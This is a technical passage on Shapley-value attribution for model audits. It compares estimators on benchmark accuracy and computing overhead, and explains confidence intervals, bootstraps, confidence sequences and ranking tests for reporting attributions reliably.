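The richer surrogate is four times worse than the simpler one at 1,100 calls, equally good at 1,600 and more than twice as good at 10,000. With cross-fitting, a bad surrogate leaves the estimates unbiased but can make them noisier than they would be without a surrogate.

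The experiments follow this pattern. Witter and colleagues found that Regression MSR with trees did worse than KernelSHAP at small budgets and generally better than Leverage SHAP at larger ones. Adding interactions to OddSHAP at a fixed budget first lowered the error, then raised it through overfitting. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of EASE. The simpler version's surrogate has one coefficient per feature, plus an intercept and two terms for coalition size, while the richer version's has a separate coefficient for each combination of feature and size. For a hundred features, that is 103 coefficients against about 10,000. The richer version was generally better with 40 features, but the simpler one overtook it as the number of features grew and the number of calls per feature fell.

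With fewer than ten calls per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the tree ensemble's Shapley values without a correction. For a hundred features, this happens below 1,000 calls, where many language-model audits are likely to fall. The ensemble's built-in regularization keeps the variance low, but skipping the correction brings back the surrogate's bias, which repeating the audit at the same budget would not reveal.

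## Benchmarks against exact Shapley values

An auditor who reports a tree surrogate's values without correcting them can't detect their bias, because the exact Shapley values are unknown. Researchers therefore test estimators on problems they can also solve exactly. With about a hundred features, a few thousand model calls often reduce the error to a few per cent, whereas the guarantees require hundreds of thousands. The best estimator depends on the number of calls available and the kind of model.

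### Where the exact values come from

With up to about 20 features, researchers can score every coalition. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) tested estimators on 15 problems, ten of which are this small. The largest of the ten has 1,048,576 coalitions. Researchers need to compute the scores only once and can then look them up in later tests instead of running the model.

For more features, the audited model has to be an ensemble of decision trees, because an algorithm called TreeSHAP finds exact Shapley values for trees without listing the coalitions. Suppose that masking replaces the missing features with values from one other row of data. An input reaches a leaf of the tree if it meets every condition on the path to that leaf. Let A be the features whose conditions only the audited input meets, and B those whose conditions only the replacement row meets. The mixed input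 then reaches the leaf exactly when S contains all of A and none of B. (If neither row meets some condition, no coalition reaches the leaf.)

Now add the features in random order. A feature in A gets credit for the leaf if it arrives after the rest of A and before all of B. A feature in B gets the blame if it is the first of B to arrive and all of A is already there. With a features in A and b in B, the Shapley values for a leaf worth 1 are

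$$\phi_i=\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in A,\qquad \phi_i=-\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ for } i\in B$$

For a = 2 and b = 1, this gives 1/6 to each feature in A and −1/3 to the feature in B. Multiplying these numbers by the leaf's value, summing the results over all leaves and averaging over the replacement rows gives the exact attributions. The work grows with the number of leaves and replacement rows instead of with 2^n.

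### What the error figures mean

Many benchmarks report the mean squared error in the units of the model's output, which makes errors on different models impossible to compare. Rundel and colleagues divide by the size of the true attributions:

$$\text{normalised error}=\frac{\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}$$

The square root of the normalised error is the typical error per feature as a fraction of the typical attribution, with both measured as root mean squares. A normalised error of 0.01 therefore means a typical error of 10%. An estimator that returned 0 for every feature would have a typical error of 100%.

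A few large attributions can raise the typical attribution, so error expressed as a percentage of it understates the uncertainty about minor features. If the typical error is 4% of the typical attribution and is spread evenly across features, a feature with a tenth of the typical attribution has an error of about 40% of its own value.

### Results at about 100 calls per feature

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* compares OddSHAP with earlier methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models. The table gives each method's average rank over all eight models and its mean squared error on two of them. DistilBERT is a small language model that classifies film reviews, here 14-token excerpts, as positive or negative. Crime is a tree ensemble that predicts crime figures for US communities from 101 features.

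| Estimator | Average rank | DistilBERT, 1,440 calls (× 10⁻⁵) | Crime, 11,126 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 4.6 | 0.13 |
| Regression MSR | 2.62 | 3.1 | 0.56 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.25 | 7.7 | 0.75 |
| Tree surrogate, no correction | 5.00 | 36 | 5.3 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 62 | 2.7 |
| SVARM | 6.75 | 37 | 15 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 7.75 | 75 | 36 |
| FourierSHAP | 9.12 | 1,900 | 190 |

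OddSHAP came first on all four models with at least 60 features and second on the other four. On Crime, its mean squared error was 4.3 times lower than that of Regression MSR and about 21 times lower than that of permutation sampling. Permutation sampling's error is inversely proportional to the number of calls, so it would need around 230,000 calls to match OddSHAP's error at 11,126.

Regression MSR did better on both neural networks, DistilBERT and an image classifier. The difference on DistilBERT is modest, a factor of 1.5 in squared error or 1.2 in typical error. Each text excerpt has only 16,384 coalitions, so 1,440 calls cover 9% of them. An auditor with so few features could consider computing the exact Shapley values.

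Correcting the tree surrogate's bias, as Regression MSR does, reduced the mean squared error on every model relative to the uncorrected surrogate, by factors from 1.4 to 12. The reduction was nearly tenfold on Crime and about twelvefold on DistilBERT.

SVARM ranks below permutation sampling even though its guarantee for a hundred features requires fewer calls. It was more accurate than permutation sampling on both neural networks but less accurate on all six tree ensembles. This fits the earlier analysis, in which SVARM's error depends on how much the scores vary and permutation sampling's error depends on how much a feature's contributions vary. In a tree ensemble with many features, most contributions are probably close to zero. It is unclear whether the comparison used plain SVARM or Stratified SVARM, so the low rank may not apply to the stratified version.

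The table leaves out standard KernelSHAP. In their own tests, Musco and Witter found that Leverage SHAP roughly halved the error of an optimised KernelSHAP. Witter and colleagues tested Regression MSR with trees on eight datasets, using 10 to 640 calls per feature. Its squared error was up to 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP, 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP and 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling. These figures suggest that KernelSHAP had about 1.9 times the squared error of Leverage SHAP, which agrees with Musco and Witter's result. The typical error is the square root of this, so it differs by a factor of about 1.4.

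These ratios don't hold everywhere. On Crime, Regression MSR has a lower mean error than Leverage SHAP in the table, but its median over the 30 predictions is higher, 0.36 against 0.27. A few predictions with large errors raised the mean for Leverage SHAP. Rundel and colleagues also tested a tree ensemble trained on the Crime data, and at 8,192 calls the normalised error of Regression MSR was about 11 times that of Leverage SHAP. The first comparison built its surrogate trees with LightGBM and the second with XGBoost, which may explain much of the difference. An auditor who chooses Regression MSR must therefore also choose a surrogate, and that can affect the error more than the choice of method.

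Neither comparison includes EASE. Liu and colleagues found that EASE had an advantage over Regression MSR, but Regression MSR's ranking varies so much that this doesn't indicate how EASE would compare with OddSHAP.

### Results at small budgets

Many audits can't make 100 calls per feature. The next table converts the normalised errors that Rundel and colleagues report into typical errors per feature, as percentages of the typical attribution. The film reviews are again 14 tokens long, and the model is again DistilBERT.

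| Estimator | Crime, 256 calls | Crime, 512 | Crime, 1,024 | Crime, 8,192 | Reviews, 256 | Reviews, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 26% | 14% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 25% | 10% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Permutation sampling | 28% | 18% | 13% | 4.6% | 31% | 16% |
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 45% | 28% | 18% | 5.7% | 18% | 7.3% |
| Regression MSR | 36% | 29% | 21% | 6.3% | 15% | 4.2% |
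| SVARM | 232% | 205% | 126% | 14% | 27% | 9.6% |

On Crime, OddSHAP has no advantage at 256 calls and is clearly less accurate than Leverage SHAP at 512. It overtakes Leverage SHAP at about 1,000 calls, which is also where it stops returning the surrogate's uncorrected values. At 1,024 calls its regression has only two interaction terms, so it is nearly the same estimator as Leverage SHAP. At 8,192 calls it can fit 719 interaction terms, and its squared error is less than half that of Leverage SHAP.

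The other four problems with more than 60 features show a similar pattern. At 256 and 512 calls, OddSHAP has the lower error in some comparisons and Leverage SHAP in others, but at 2,048 calls OddSHAP has the lower error on all four problems. Leverage SHAP is therefore a reasonable choice below ten calls per feature. It has no surrogate to tune, and its estimates have no lasting bias.

Permutation sampling performs better at small budgets than you would expect from its overall rank. At 256 calls on Crime, enough for only two or three complete orderings, its error is 28%, close to the best in the table. SVARM's error there is 232%, which is worse than reporting 0 for every feature. Crime has 101 features, so SVARM would use most of its 256 calls to get a first value for each average it keeps.

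KernelSHAP looks much weaker in Rundel and colleagues' tests than in Musco and Witter's. At 1,024 model calls on the Crime dataset, its squared error is about nine times that of Leverage SHAP, rather than twice. Rundel and colleagues used paired sampling for Leverage SHAP but not for KernelSHAP, which probably explains much of the gap. An auditor who already uses KernelSHAP may therefore gain more from sampling coalitions in pairs than from changing the distribution of their sizes.

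The percentages are also lower than an ordinary average would give, because Rundel and colleagues summarise the 30 cases of each problem by a geometric mean, which gives little weight to the occasional bad result. For Leverage SHAP on the reviews at 256 calls, using the ordinary mean of the squared errors raises the typical error from 15% to 24%. An auditor examining a single output can't know whether it is one of the harder cases.

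### Choosing coalitions during the audit

The estimators described so far draw coalitions by size and treat any two coalitions of the same size as equally useful. An adaptive method can learn which features matter and choose coalitions that provide more information about them. The stratified Bernstein method of Burgess and Chapman also adapts, but only in how many draws it allocates to each stratum. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses each coalition individually.

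Their method models v with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the scores of any set of coalitions are jointly normal. The assumed covariance between two scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[v(S),v(T)\big]=\sigma^2\prod_{j\in S\triangle T}\beta_j,\qquad 0<\beta_j<1$$

where S △ T contains the features that are in one coalition but not the other. Each feature has its own β, which the method estimates from the scores. If β is 0.95 for one passage, adding or removing it hardly changes the predicted score. If β is 0.3 for another, two coalitions that differ only in that passage can have very different scores.

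After each call, the process gives an updated prediction for every unscored coalition, together with its uncertainty. Because Shapley values are weighted sums of scores, they also have a joint normal distribution, and its mean serves as the estimate. ShaplEIG then picks the coalition whose score would tell it most about all the Shapley values together. This expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{gain}(S)=-\tfrac12\ln\big(1-R^2(S)\big)$$

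where R²(S) is the share of the remaining variance in v(S) that the Shapley values account for. A coalition with a very uncertain score can still have a low gain if the uncertainty comes from interactions that have little bearing on the attributions.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Score n + 1 coalitions drawn by leverage.
2. Fit the β values.
3. Calculate the gain of up to 1,024 candidate coalitions, or of all of them if n is small.
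4. Score the candidate with the highest gain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 makes the method adaptive. For fixed β values, the uncertainty depends only on which coalitions the auditor has scored, not on the results, so the auditor could plan the whole sequence in advance. The same is true of linear surrogates like KernelSHAP's.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 problems with 8 to 101 features and at most 512 calls. Most involve tabular data or retraining small models, and three involve image classifiers. ShaplEIG had the best overall accuracy. Other methods overtook it only briefly and by small margins, and only Regression MSR sometimes came close. However, four of the problems have only 8 or 9 features, so 512 calls are enough to score every coalition.

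They also combined the same Gaussian process with simpler ways of choosing coalitions, to test whether the model or the choice of coalitions was responsible. Leverage sampling sometimes did nearly as well as ShaplEIG. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain score often did worse than choosing at random. On the largest problems, the simpler methods did slightly better for roughly the first 100 calls, probably because the β values are hard to estimate from so few scores.

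The drawback is the time spent refitting between calls, which took up to two minutes per step for problems with at most 16 features and up to 25 minutes for those with about 100. This is acceptable if each call requires retraining a model, but not if a call takes a second.

### Reducing the overhead

ShapleyOG keeps the same criterion but computes it much faster. It scores coalitions in pairs and fits the Gaussian process only to the odd part of v. For given β values, this gives exactly the same estimates and uncertainties as fitting all the scores, with half as many rows of data. The slowest matrix operation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rows, so it becomes up to eight times faster. ShapleyOG also refits the β values only when the number of calls reaches a power of two, and between refits it updates its earlier calculations instead of repeating them.

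For 2,048 calls on Crime, these changes reduced the overhead as follows:

| Version | Overhead |
|---|---|
| ShaplEIG | 18.1 hours |
| Refitting only at powers of two | 15.3 minutes |
| Updating calculations between refits | 6.6 minutes |
| Faster numerical integration for the Shapley covariances | 2.5 minutes |
| Choosing pairs and fitting only the odd part | 49 seconds |

Across the 15 problems, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than Rundel and colleagues' implementation of ShaplEIG. Its squared error was 3% higher on average, but on individual problems it ranged from about half to 1.5 times that of ShaplEIG.

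The next table compares ShapleyOG's typical errors with those of the best non-adaptive estimator in each case. MIC and Forest Fires are tabular datasets with 111 and 13 features, respectively.

| Problem and budget | ShapleyOG | Best non-adaptive estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Crime, 256 calls | 8.4% | 25% (Leverage SHAP) |
| Crime, 1,024 calls | 2.7% | 5.7% (OddSHAP) |
| MIC, 512 calls | 3.5% | 10% (OddSHAP) |
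| Reviews, 256 calls | 14% | 15% (Regression MSR) |
| Reviews, 1,024 calls | 4.6% | 4.2% (Regression MSR) |
| Forest Fires, 256 calls | 33% | 29% (Leverage SHAP) |

The gains are large on the five tree ensembles with 64 or more features, where ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget. It can learn early in these problems that many features hardly matter. It had almost no advantage on the film reviews, the only text problem. Other estimators did better only on problems with at most 20 features, and Rundel and colleagues don't know what property of those problems is responsible.

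They calculate that ShapleyOG beats every competitor at equal total computing time when a call takes about 0.1 seconds or more. On MIC, for example, 2,048 calls at 0.1 seconds each take 205 seconds, and ShapleyOG's overhead adds 84, for a total of 289. OddSHAP could make at most 2,890 calls in that time, and it is less accurate than ShapleyOG even with 4,096. At 0.01 seconds per call, ShapleyOG needs 104 seconds in total, enough for OddSHAP to make more than 8,192 calls and get a better result. For a language model that takes one second per call, the overhead would be about 4% of the total.

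This calculation assumes that every method makes its calls sequentially. OddSHAP and Leverage SHAP can fix their coalitions in advance and run them in parallel, while ShapleyOG must wait for each pair of scores before it chooses the next. An auditor who can run fifty calls at once may therefore finish sooner with a non-adaptive estimator, even if each call is slow. If the main constraint is the price per call, the number of calls matters most, and ShapleyOG needed up to about half as many as OddSHAP for the same accuracy.

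The number of features also sets a minimum budget. ShapleyOG starts by evaluating the empty and full coalitions, each feature alone, and each coalition missing one feature, which takes 2n + 2 calls for n features. With a hundred features, that is 202 calls before any adaptive choice. Rundel and colleagues also ran it on a tree ensemble with 1,024 features, where the typical error was 2.5% with 4,096 calls and 1.7% with 8,192. The overhead was about 45 minutes. They didn't run the other estimators on this problem, so the result shows that ShapleyOG is feasible at that size but not that it is better than the others.

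### How far the results carry over to language models

None of these benchmarks includes a frontier language model. DistilBERT, a 2019 model, is the only language model in the OddSHAP and ShapleyOG tests, and the ShaplEIG tests have none. Every problem with more than 20 features uses a tree ensemble, because the researchers could obtain exact values at that size only for trees. The benchmarks therefore don't show how well the methods work on neural networks with long inputs.

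Tree ensembles appear to be easier to attribute accurately than language models. Leverage SHAP has a typical error of 4% on Crime with 2,048 calls (about 20 per feature), but 15% on the film reviews with 256 calls (about 18 per feature). The number of calls per feature is therefore a poor guide to the expected error when an auditor moves from a tree ensemble to a language model.

Interactions between features may be part of the reason. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses 100,000 calls per model to estimate how much of the variation in v comes from interactions of each order. Interactions among more than five features accounted for almost none of the variation in the tree ensembles, but a significant share in DistilBERT and the image classifier.

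An estimator that does best on tabular data can do badly on text, as FFD-RD did in the same comparison. FFD-RD scores a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. On a tree ensemble for cancer data with 30 features, it had the lowest squared error of all, less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT, its squared error was 35 times that of OddSHAP and larger even than that of permutation sampling.

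A related concern is that a surrogate made of trees may imitate a tree ensemble more easily than a neural network. Regression MSR's good results on DistilBERT are evidence against this, but they come from excerpts of only 14 tokens. VeriSHAP computes exact Shapley values for neural networks. Measured against those values, Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than KernelSHAP, while the estimator with a tree surrogate was volatile. Leverage SHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP therefore looks more dependable than Regression MSR's advantage over Leverage SHAP.

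The benchmark problems also return the same score each time the same coalition is evaluated, whereas scores vary when a language model writes a new answer for each call. ShapleyOG's default settings assume almost no noise, so it could treat random differences between answers as real effects. An auditor would have to raise the assumed noise level or score a fixed response. High scores on the faithfulness tests that language-model studies use would not show that the estimates are accurate, because those tests don't compare attributions with exact Shapley values.

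An auditor can run a small benchmark on the audited model. If the auditor groups a long prompt into ten passages, there are few enough coalitions to score them all. These scores give the passages' exact Shapley values under the chosen masking rule, and the auditor can store them and test any number of estimators without calling the model again. The ranking of estimators may change when the auditor splits the prompt into a hundred sentences, but it is at least based on the audited model and the kind of text being audited.

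## Estimating the error from the audit's own samples

An auditor can compare an estimate with exact values for ten passages, but exact values aren't available for a hundred sentences, so the auditor has to estimate the error from the same calls that produced the attributions. The usual result is a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated audits. Several common practices push the actual percentage, called the interval's coverage, below the stated 95%.

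### Intervals from the normal approximation

Every ordering in permutation sampling gives an independent credit for each feature. If feature i's credits over k orderings have a standard deviation of s_i, the central limit theorem gives an approximate 95% interval of

$$\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt k}$$

Suppose an auditor draws 100 orderings of the three passages, and A comes before B in 54 of them. A's credits average 0.432 with a standard deviation of 0.40, so the interval is 0.432 ± 0.079, or 0.35 to 0.51, which contains the true value of 0.4.

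An auditor comparing two features has to account for the dependence between their credits. Each ordering gives 0.8 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, so the difference is always 0.8 or −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.8. An auditor who treated the credits as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 0.57, and the interval for the difference would be 29% too narrow. Taking the difference within each ordering and applying the formula to those differences avoids this error.

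KernelSHAP fits all its attributions in one regression, so there are no separate credits whose spread the auditor could measure. Covert and Lee suggest also fitting smaller batches of b calls, measuring how much the batch estimates vary, and scaling the result to the full m calls:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac bm\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat\phi_i^{(b)}\big)$$

Suppose an audit of 20 documents makes 4,000 calls in 20 batches of 200, and the batch estimates for one document have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the full estimate is 0.05 · √(200/4,000), or 0.011. If the estimate is 0.12, the interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.14.

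The scaling assumes that the variance falls in proportion to 1/m. Covert and Lee observed this but could not prove it. *Shapley Values* proves it for large samples and gives a formula for the variance, which the auditor can estimate from the regression's residuals without batches. With four features, the formula closely matched the spread of 1,000 simulated audits at 256 draws each. That match is weak evidence for an audit of a hundred features with a few hundred calls, because four features have only 14 intermediate coalitions, so 256 draws score each one about 18 times.

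The batches also have to be large. With a hundred features, a batch of 200 calls has only about two calls per coefficient, and a regression that small has roughly twice the variance that the 1/m rule predicts. The scaled interval would then be about 40% too wide. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) presents three ways to estimate KernelSHAP's variance and reports that one of them occasionally gave highly inaccurate results. The auditor can compute two of these estimates and compare them without extra model calls. With paired sampling, the auditor should treat each pair as one observation, because its two calls are not independent.

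Covert and Lee also use the standard error to forecast how many calls an audit will need. They stop when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. Suppose that after 1,000 calls the largest standard error is 0.02 and the attributions span 0.4, a ratio of 5%. Reducing the ratio to 1% takes 25 times as many calls, or 25,000. In their tests, the forecasts started too high and became more accurate as calls accumulated.

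All these intervals leave out the effect of any random choice made once and kept for the whole audit, such as a single set of replacement rows. Covert and Lee describe a version of KernelSHAP for random value functions that redraws the random element for each coalition, so the spread includes it. The auditor still has to average several calls for the empty and full inputs, because an error in either one shifts the total that the attributions must sum to.

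### Bootstraps for sampling without replacement

To bootstrap the standard error, the auditor draws a new sample from the coalitions already scored, refits the attributions, and repeats this a few hundred times. The standard deviation of each attribution across the refits is its estimated standard error.

The ordinary bootstrap resamples with replacement, which is wrong for an audit that never scores the same coalition twice. Once such an audit has scored every coalition, its attributions are exact, but the bootstrap would still give a nonzero error estimate. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) corrects this for KernelSHAP with methods from survey sampling. Its design fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance and draws them in complementary pairs.

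Let f be the share of the coalitions of a given size that the audit has scored. In Aanes's new Symmetric bootstrap, a scored coalition appears in each resample once with probability f, and zero times or twice with probability (1 − f)/2 each. The number of appearances has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 − f. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance of the estimate by the same factor, 1 − f. If the audit scored 20 of 40 coalitions, each resample omits 5, keeps 10 once and doubles 5. If it scored all 40, every resample is the same and the standard error is 0.

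Aanes compared this method with the doubled half bootstrap, which Antal and Tillé published in 2014, and with the bootstrap in shapr, an R package that samples with replacement. Each of the two tests ran 300 audits of a linear model of life expectancy and compared the bootstrap standard errors with the actual spread of the 300 results.

| Bootstrap | 5 features, 14 of 30 intermediate coalitions | 16 features, 400 of 65,534 |
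|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | slightly too small for some features | close |
| Doubled half | poor | close |
| shapr | sometimes too large | too small for most features |

In the smaller test, an average of 50 of 300 Doubled half resamples had too few different coalitions to determine the attributions, compared with 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap.

Aanes does not report coverage. An accurate standard error gives the right coverage only if the estimates are nearly unbiased and roughly normal. The correction matters most when the audit scores a large share of the coalitions. With 100 features, an audit with 10,000 calls can score almost none of the coalitions of size 50, but it can score all 100 of size 1 and all 100 of size 99. Those two sizes then add nothing to the sampling error.

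### Why repeated checking breaks an interval

A 95% interval is valid when the auditor chooses the number of draws in advance. Many auditors instead watch the interval as results come in and stop when it looks good, but each look adds another chance of error. If the estimate is normally distributed and the auditor takes ten equally spaced looks, there is about a 19% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. That chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. An auditor who stops as soon as an interval excludes 0 will therefore often report an influence that doesn't exist.

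A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that contain the true value at every moment of the audit simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − α:

$$P\big(\phi_i\in C_k\ \text{for all }k\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

The auditor can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the current interval. *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, uses confidence sequences to stop as soon as the interval reaches a target width.

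The construction resembles betting. For each candidate value of φ_i, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value. If the candidate is the true value, the odds are fair or worse, so the money doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. A 95% confidence sequence contains all the candidates whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 units.

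Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, derive several such sequences. For draws from a range of width r, their Hoeffding-type sequence has the following half-width (leaving out a small gain from not repeating draws):

$$\frac r2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}2}\left(\frac{\sqrt{k_0}}k+\frac1{\sqrt{k_0}}\right)$$

The auditor chooses k₀, the number of draws at which the interval should be tightest. At k = k₀ the half-width equals that of Hoeffding's ordinary interval, and at a quarter of k₀ or four times k₀ it is only 25% wider. Permission to look at any time therefore costs little. The larger cost comes from relying on the range instead of the variance. The empirical Bernstein version recovers much of it by using the variance observed so far. For 1,000 contributions between 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the half-widths are:

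| Interval | Half-width | Valid when stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.006 | no |
| Empirical Bernstein sequence | about 0.011 | yes |
| Hoeffding-type sequence | 0.043 | yes |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas illustrate the method with seven people who share a ride along one street. Travelling alone would cost them 1, 10, 40, 80, 130, 175 and 200, and a group pays the cost of its farthest member. The empirical Bernstein sequence identified the person with the highest Shapley value after 1,252 of the 5,040 possible orderings. That person's value is 81.8, and the next highest is 56.8. The example shows that the stopping rule works, but not that it reduces the number of calls. Seven people form only 128 coalitions, so an auditor who stored the scores would have had the exact answer after 128 calls.

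Confidence sequences also work with surrogates. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds one sequence for the average of an inexpensive proxy score and another for the average difference between the proxy and the true score, then adds them. In regression adjustment, the surrogate's Shapley values are exact, so only the correction needs an interval. The sequences remain valid even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose which items to sample next, but they widen as the smallest sampling probability falls.

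### Correcting for many features

If an auditor calculates a separate 95% interval for each of a hundred features, about five intervals will miss the true value on average. The feature with the highest estimate is especially risky to report, because a large upward error may have put it first. The Bonferroni correction uses the union bound to keep the probability of any error among g statements to at most α, by allowing each statement an error probability of only α/g.

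| Statements that must all hold | Multiplier in place of 1.96 | Draws needed for the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 1.96 | 1 |
| 100 features | 3.48 | 3.2 times as many |
| All 4,950 pairs of features | 4.42 | 5.1 times as many |

The corrected intervals are also valid for a feature that the auditor picks after seeing the results. An auditor who plans in advance to check the results ten times can correct for those checks in the same way, without a confidence sequence.

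For yes-or-no questions, Holm's method is never worse than Bonferroni's. It uses each feature's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the feature had no effect. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with α/n, the next with α/(n − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its limit.

### Finding the highest-ranked features

A lender who has to give the main reasons for a refusal needs to know which features rank highest, not their exact values. Identifying those features can take far fewer calls, because the audit can stop refining its estimate for a feature once that feature is clearly in or out of the top group.

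*SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a stopping rule. To find the top four features, the auditor takes the four with the highest estimates and finds the lowest of their lower confidence limits, then finds the highest upper limit among the other features. The audit stops when the second limit exceeds the first by no more than ε. If every interval contains its feature's true Shapley value, each of the four chosen features has a value at most ε below that of the true fourth-ranked feature.

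When the estimator samples each feature separately, the auditor can also direct new draws to the two features that set those limits. This isn't possible with KernelSHAP because every call contributes to all its attributions. Kariyappa and colleagues tested both versions on neural networks for credit decisions, with ε = 0.005 and an error probability of one in a million. The table compares the calls needed under their rule with those needed to make every interval narrower than ε.

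| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP, all intervals narrow | KernelSHAP, new rule | Separate sampling, all intervals narrow | Separate sampling, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 397,607 | 27,982 |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 95,641 | 9,221 |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 53,460 | 14,485 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 10,501 | 3,184 |

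The savings range from 1.2 to 14.2 times. On the last dataset, however, scoring all 2,048 coalitions would have taken fewer calls than any of the four methods. The rule rechecks ordinary normal confidence intervals after every new draw. Kariyappa and colleagues correct for the number of features but not for these repeated checks, so their stated error probability is not strictly guaranteed.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, first examine how much of a finished ranking an auditor can trust. They test whether the first-ranked feature really exceeds all the others, then whether the second exceeds all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The test accounts for the leading feature having been chosen for its high estimate. If the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test only has to compare these two at level α/2, however many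 other features there are, so it has more power than Holm's method. Even so, at α = 0.05 the test couldn't confirm the top feature for more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs.

They then propose two algorithms that keep sampling until the test confirms the top K features:

- **SPRT-SHAP** uses KernelSHAP and checks the ranking after each batch with Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for repeated looks.
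- **StableSHAP** samples each feature separately. When it can't separate two features, it discards the draws for both and takes a new sample of the size it expects to need.

If the current estimates for two features differ by Δ and single draws have standard deviations σ_i and σ_j, the new sample size for each feature is

$$\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\Delta}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

where z is the normal multiplier, 1.645 for α = 0.1. With standard deviations of 0.2, a gap of 0.05 takes 87 draws per feature and a gap of 0.01 takes about 2,165. Nearly tied features therefore account for most of the cost.

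Goldwasser and Hooker ran each algorithm 50 times on 30 inputs from each of five datasets. The table gives the highest error rate for any input.

| Algorithm | Allowed error 10% | Allowed error 20% | Finding the top five in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableSHAP | up to 10% | up to 20% | succeeded on all five datasets |
| SPRT-SHAP | 0% | up to 8% | failed on all five at 10%, on four at 20% |

StableSHAP uses its whole error allowance, while SPRT-SHAP is so conservative that it often reaches no conclusion. StableSHAP draws fresh samples for each test, so successive tests are independent, but the chance of a false result still grows with each one. Two independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false result, have a 19% chance of producing at least one. An auditor who expects many restarts should divide the error allowance among them.

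Comparing features in the same contexts can make ranking easier. *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification* (2025) obtains one contribution for each of n features from n + 1 related coalitions. When the auditor subtracts one feature's contribution from another's, variation that affects both alike cancels. This does not help with duplicated passages if one gains exactly when the other loses, as A and B do within an ordering.

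An auditor may instead want a group of features that accounts for most of the output. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calculates lower confidence limits that hold for all features together and adds features until the limits sum to a target such as 0.9. The group's true Shapley values then also sum to at least 0.9. To conclude that the remaining features are unnecessary, the auditor must also assume that removing them reduces the output by little more than the sum of their Shapley values. This assumption fails for features that work only in combination, because removing any one of them eliminates their entire joint contribution.

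### Where intervals mislead

An interval measures how much an estimate varies, so it misses any error that is the same in every sample. For example, with the small tree surrogate that leaves out passage C, C's interval has zero width and excludes the true value. With regression adjustment, the auditor can avoid this problem by basing the interval on the residuals of calls not used to fit the surrogate.

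Rare effects cause a similar failure. Take again the feature that changes the score by 1 in one coalition out of a hundred and has a Shapley value of 0.01. The nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation has these actual coverage rates:

| Draws | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 93% |

With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that the effect never appears, in which case the estimate and its standard error are both 0. A rule that stops sampling when the standard error is small makes this worse, because it ends the audit in these cases. Confidence sequences based on a known range keep their coverage here, but their intervals are wider.

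An auditor can also get intervals from the normal distributions that ShaplEIG and ShapleyOG calculate for the Shapley values. These intervals assume that the chosen covariance formula describes the model and that the fitted β values are correct. If a passage made no difference in the first 200 calls, its β will be close to 1 and its interval will be narrow, even if the passage is decisive in some combination that the audit hasn't tried. If the β values are fixed, the intervals also don't widen when the predictions are wrong.

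An auditor can check the Gaussian process's fit by scoring 50 new random coalitions. If the fit is good, about 47 or 48 of the scores should fall within their predicted 95% intervals. The same scores can also serve as a correction sample, with the Gaussian process as the surrogate. With enough of these scores, an interval based on their residuals would not depend on the Gaussian process being correct.

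### Showing that an effect is negligible

An interval that contains 0 does not show that a feature has no influence. To make a claim of that kind, the auditor has to choose a threshold before the audit and show that the whole interval lies within it. With a threshold of 0.02, four results are possible:

| 95% interval | Effect detected | Shown to be below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.07 | yes | no |
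| −0.03 to 0.05 | no | no |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | no | yes |
| 0.005 to 0.015 | yes | yes |

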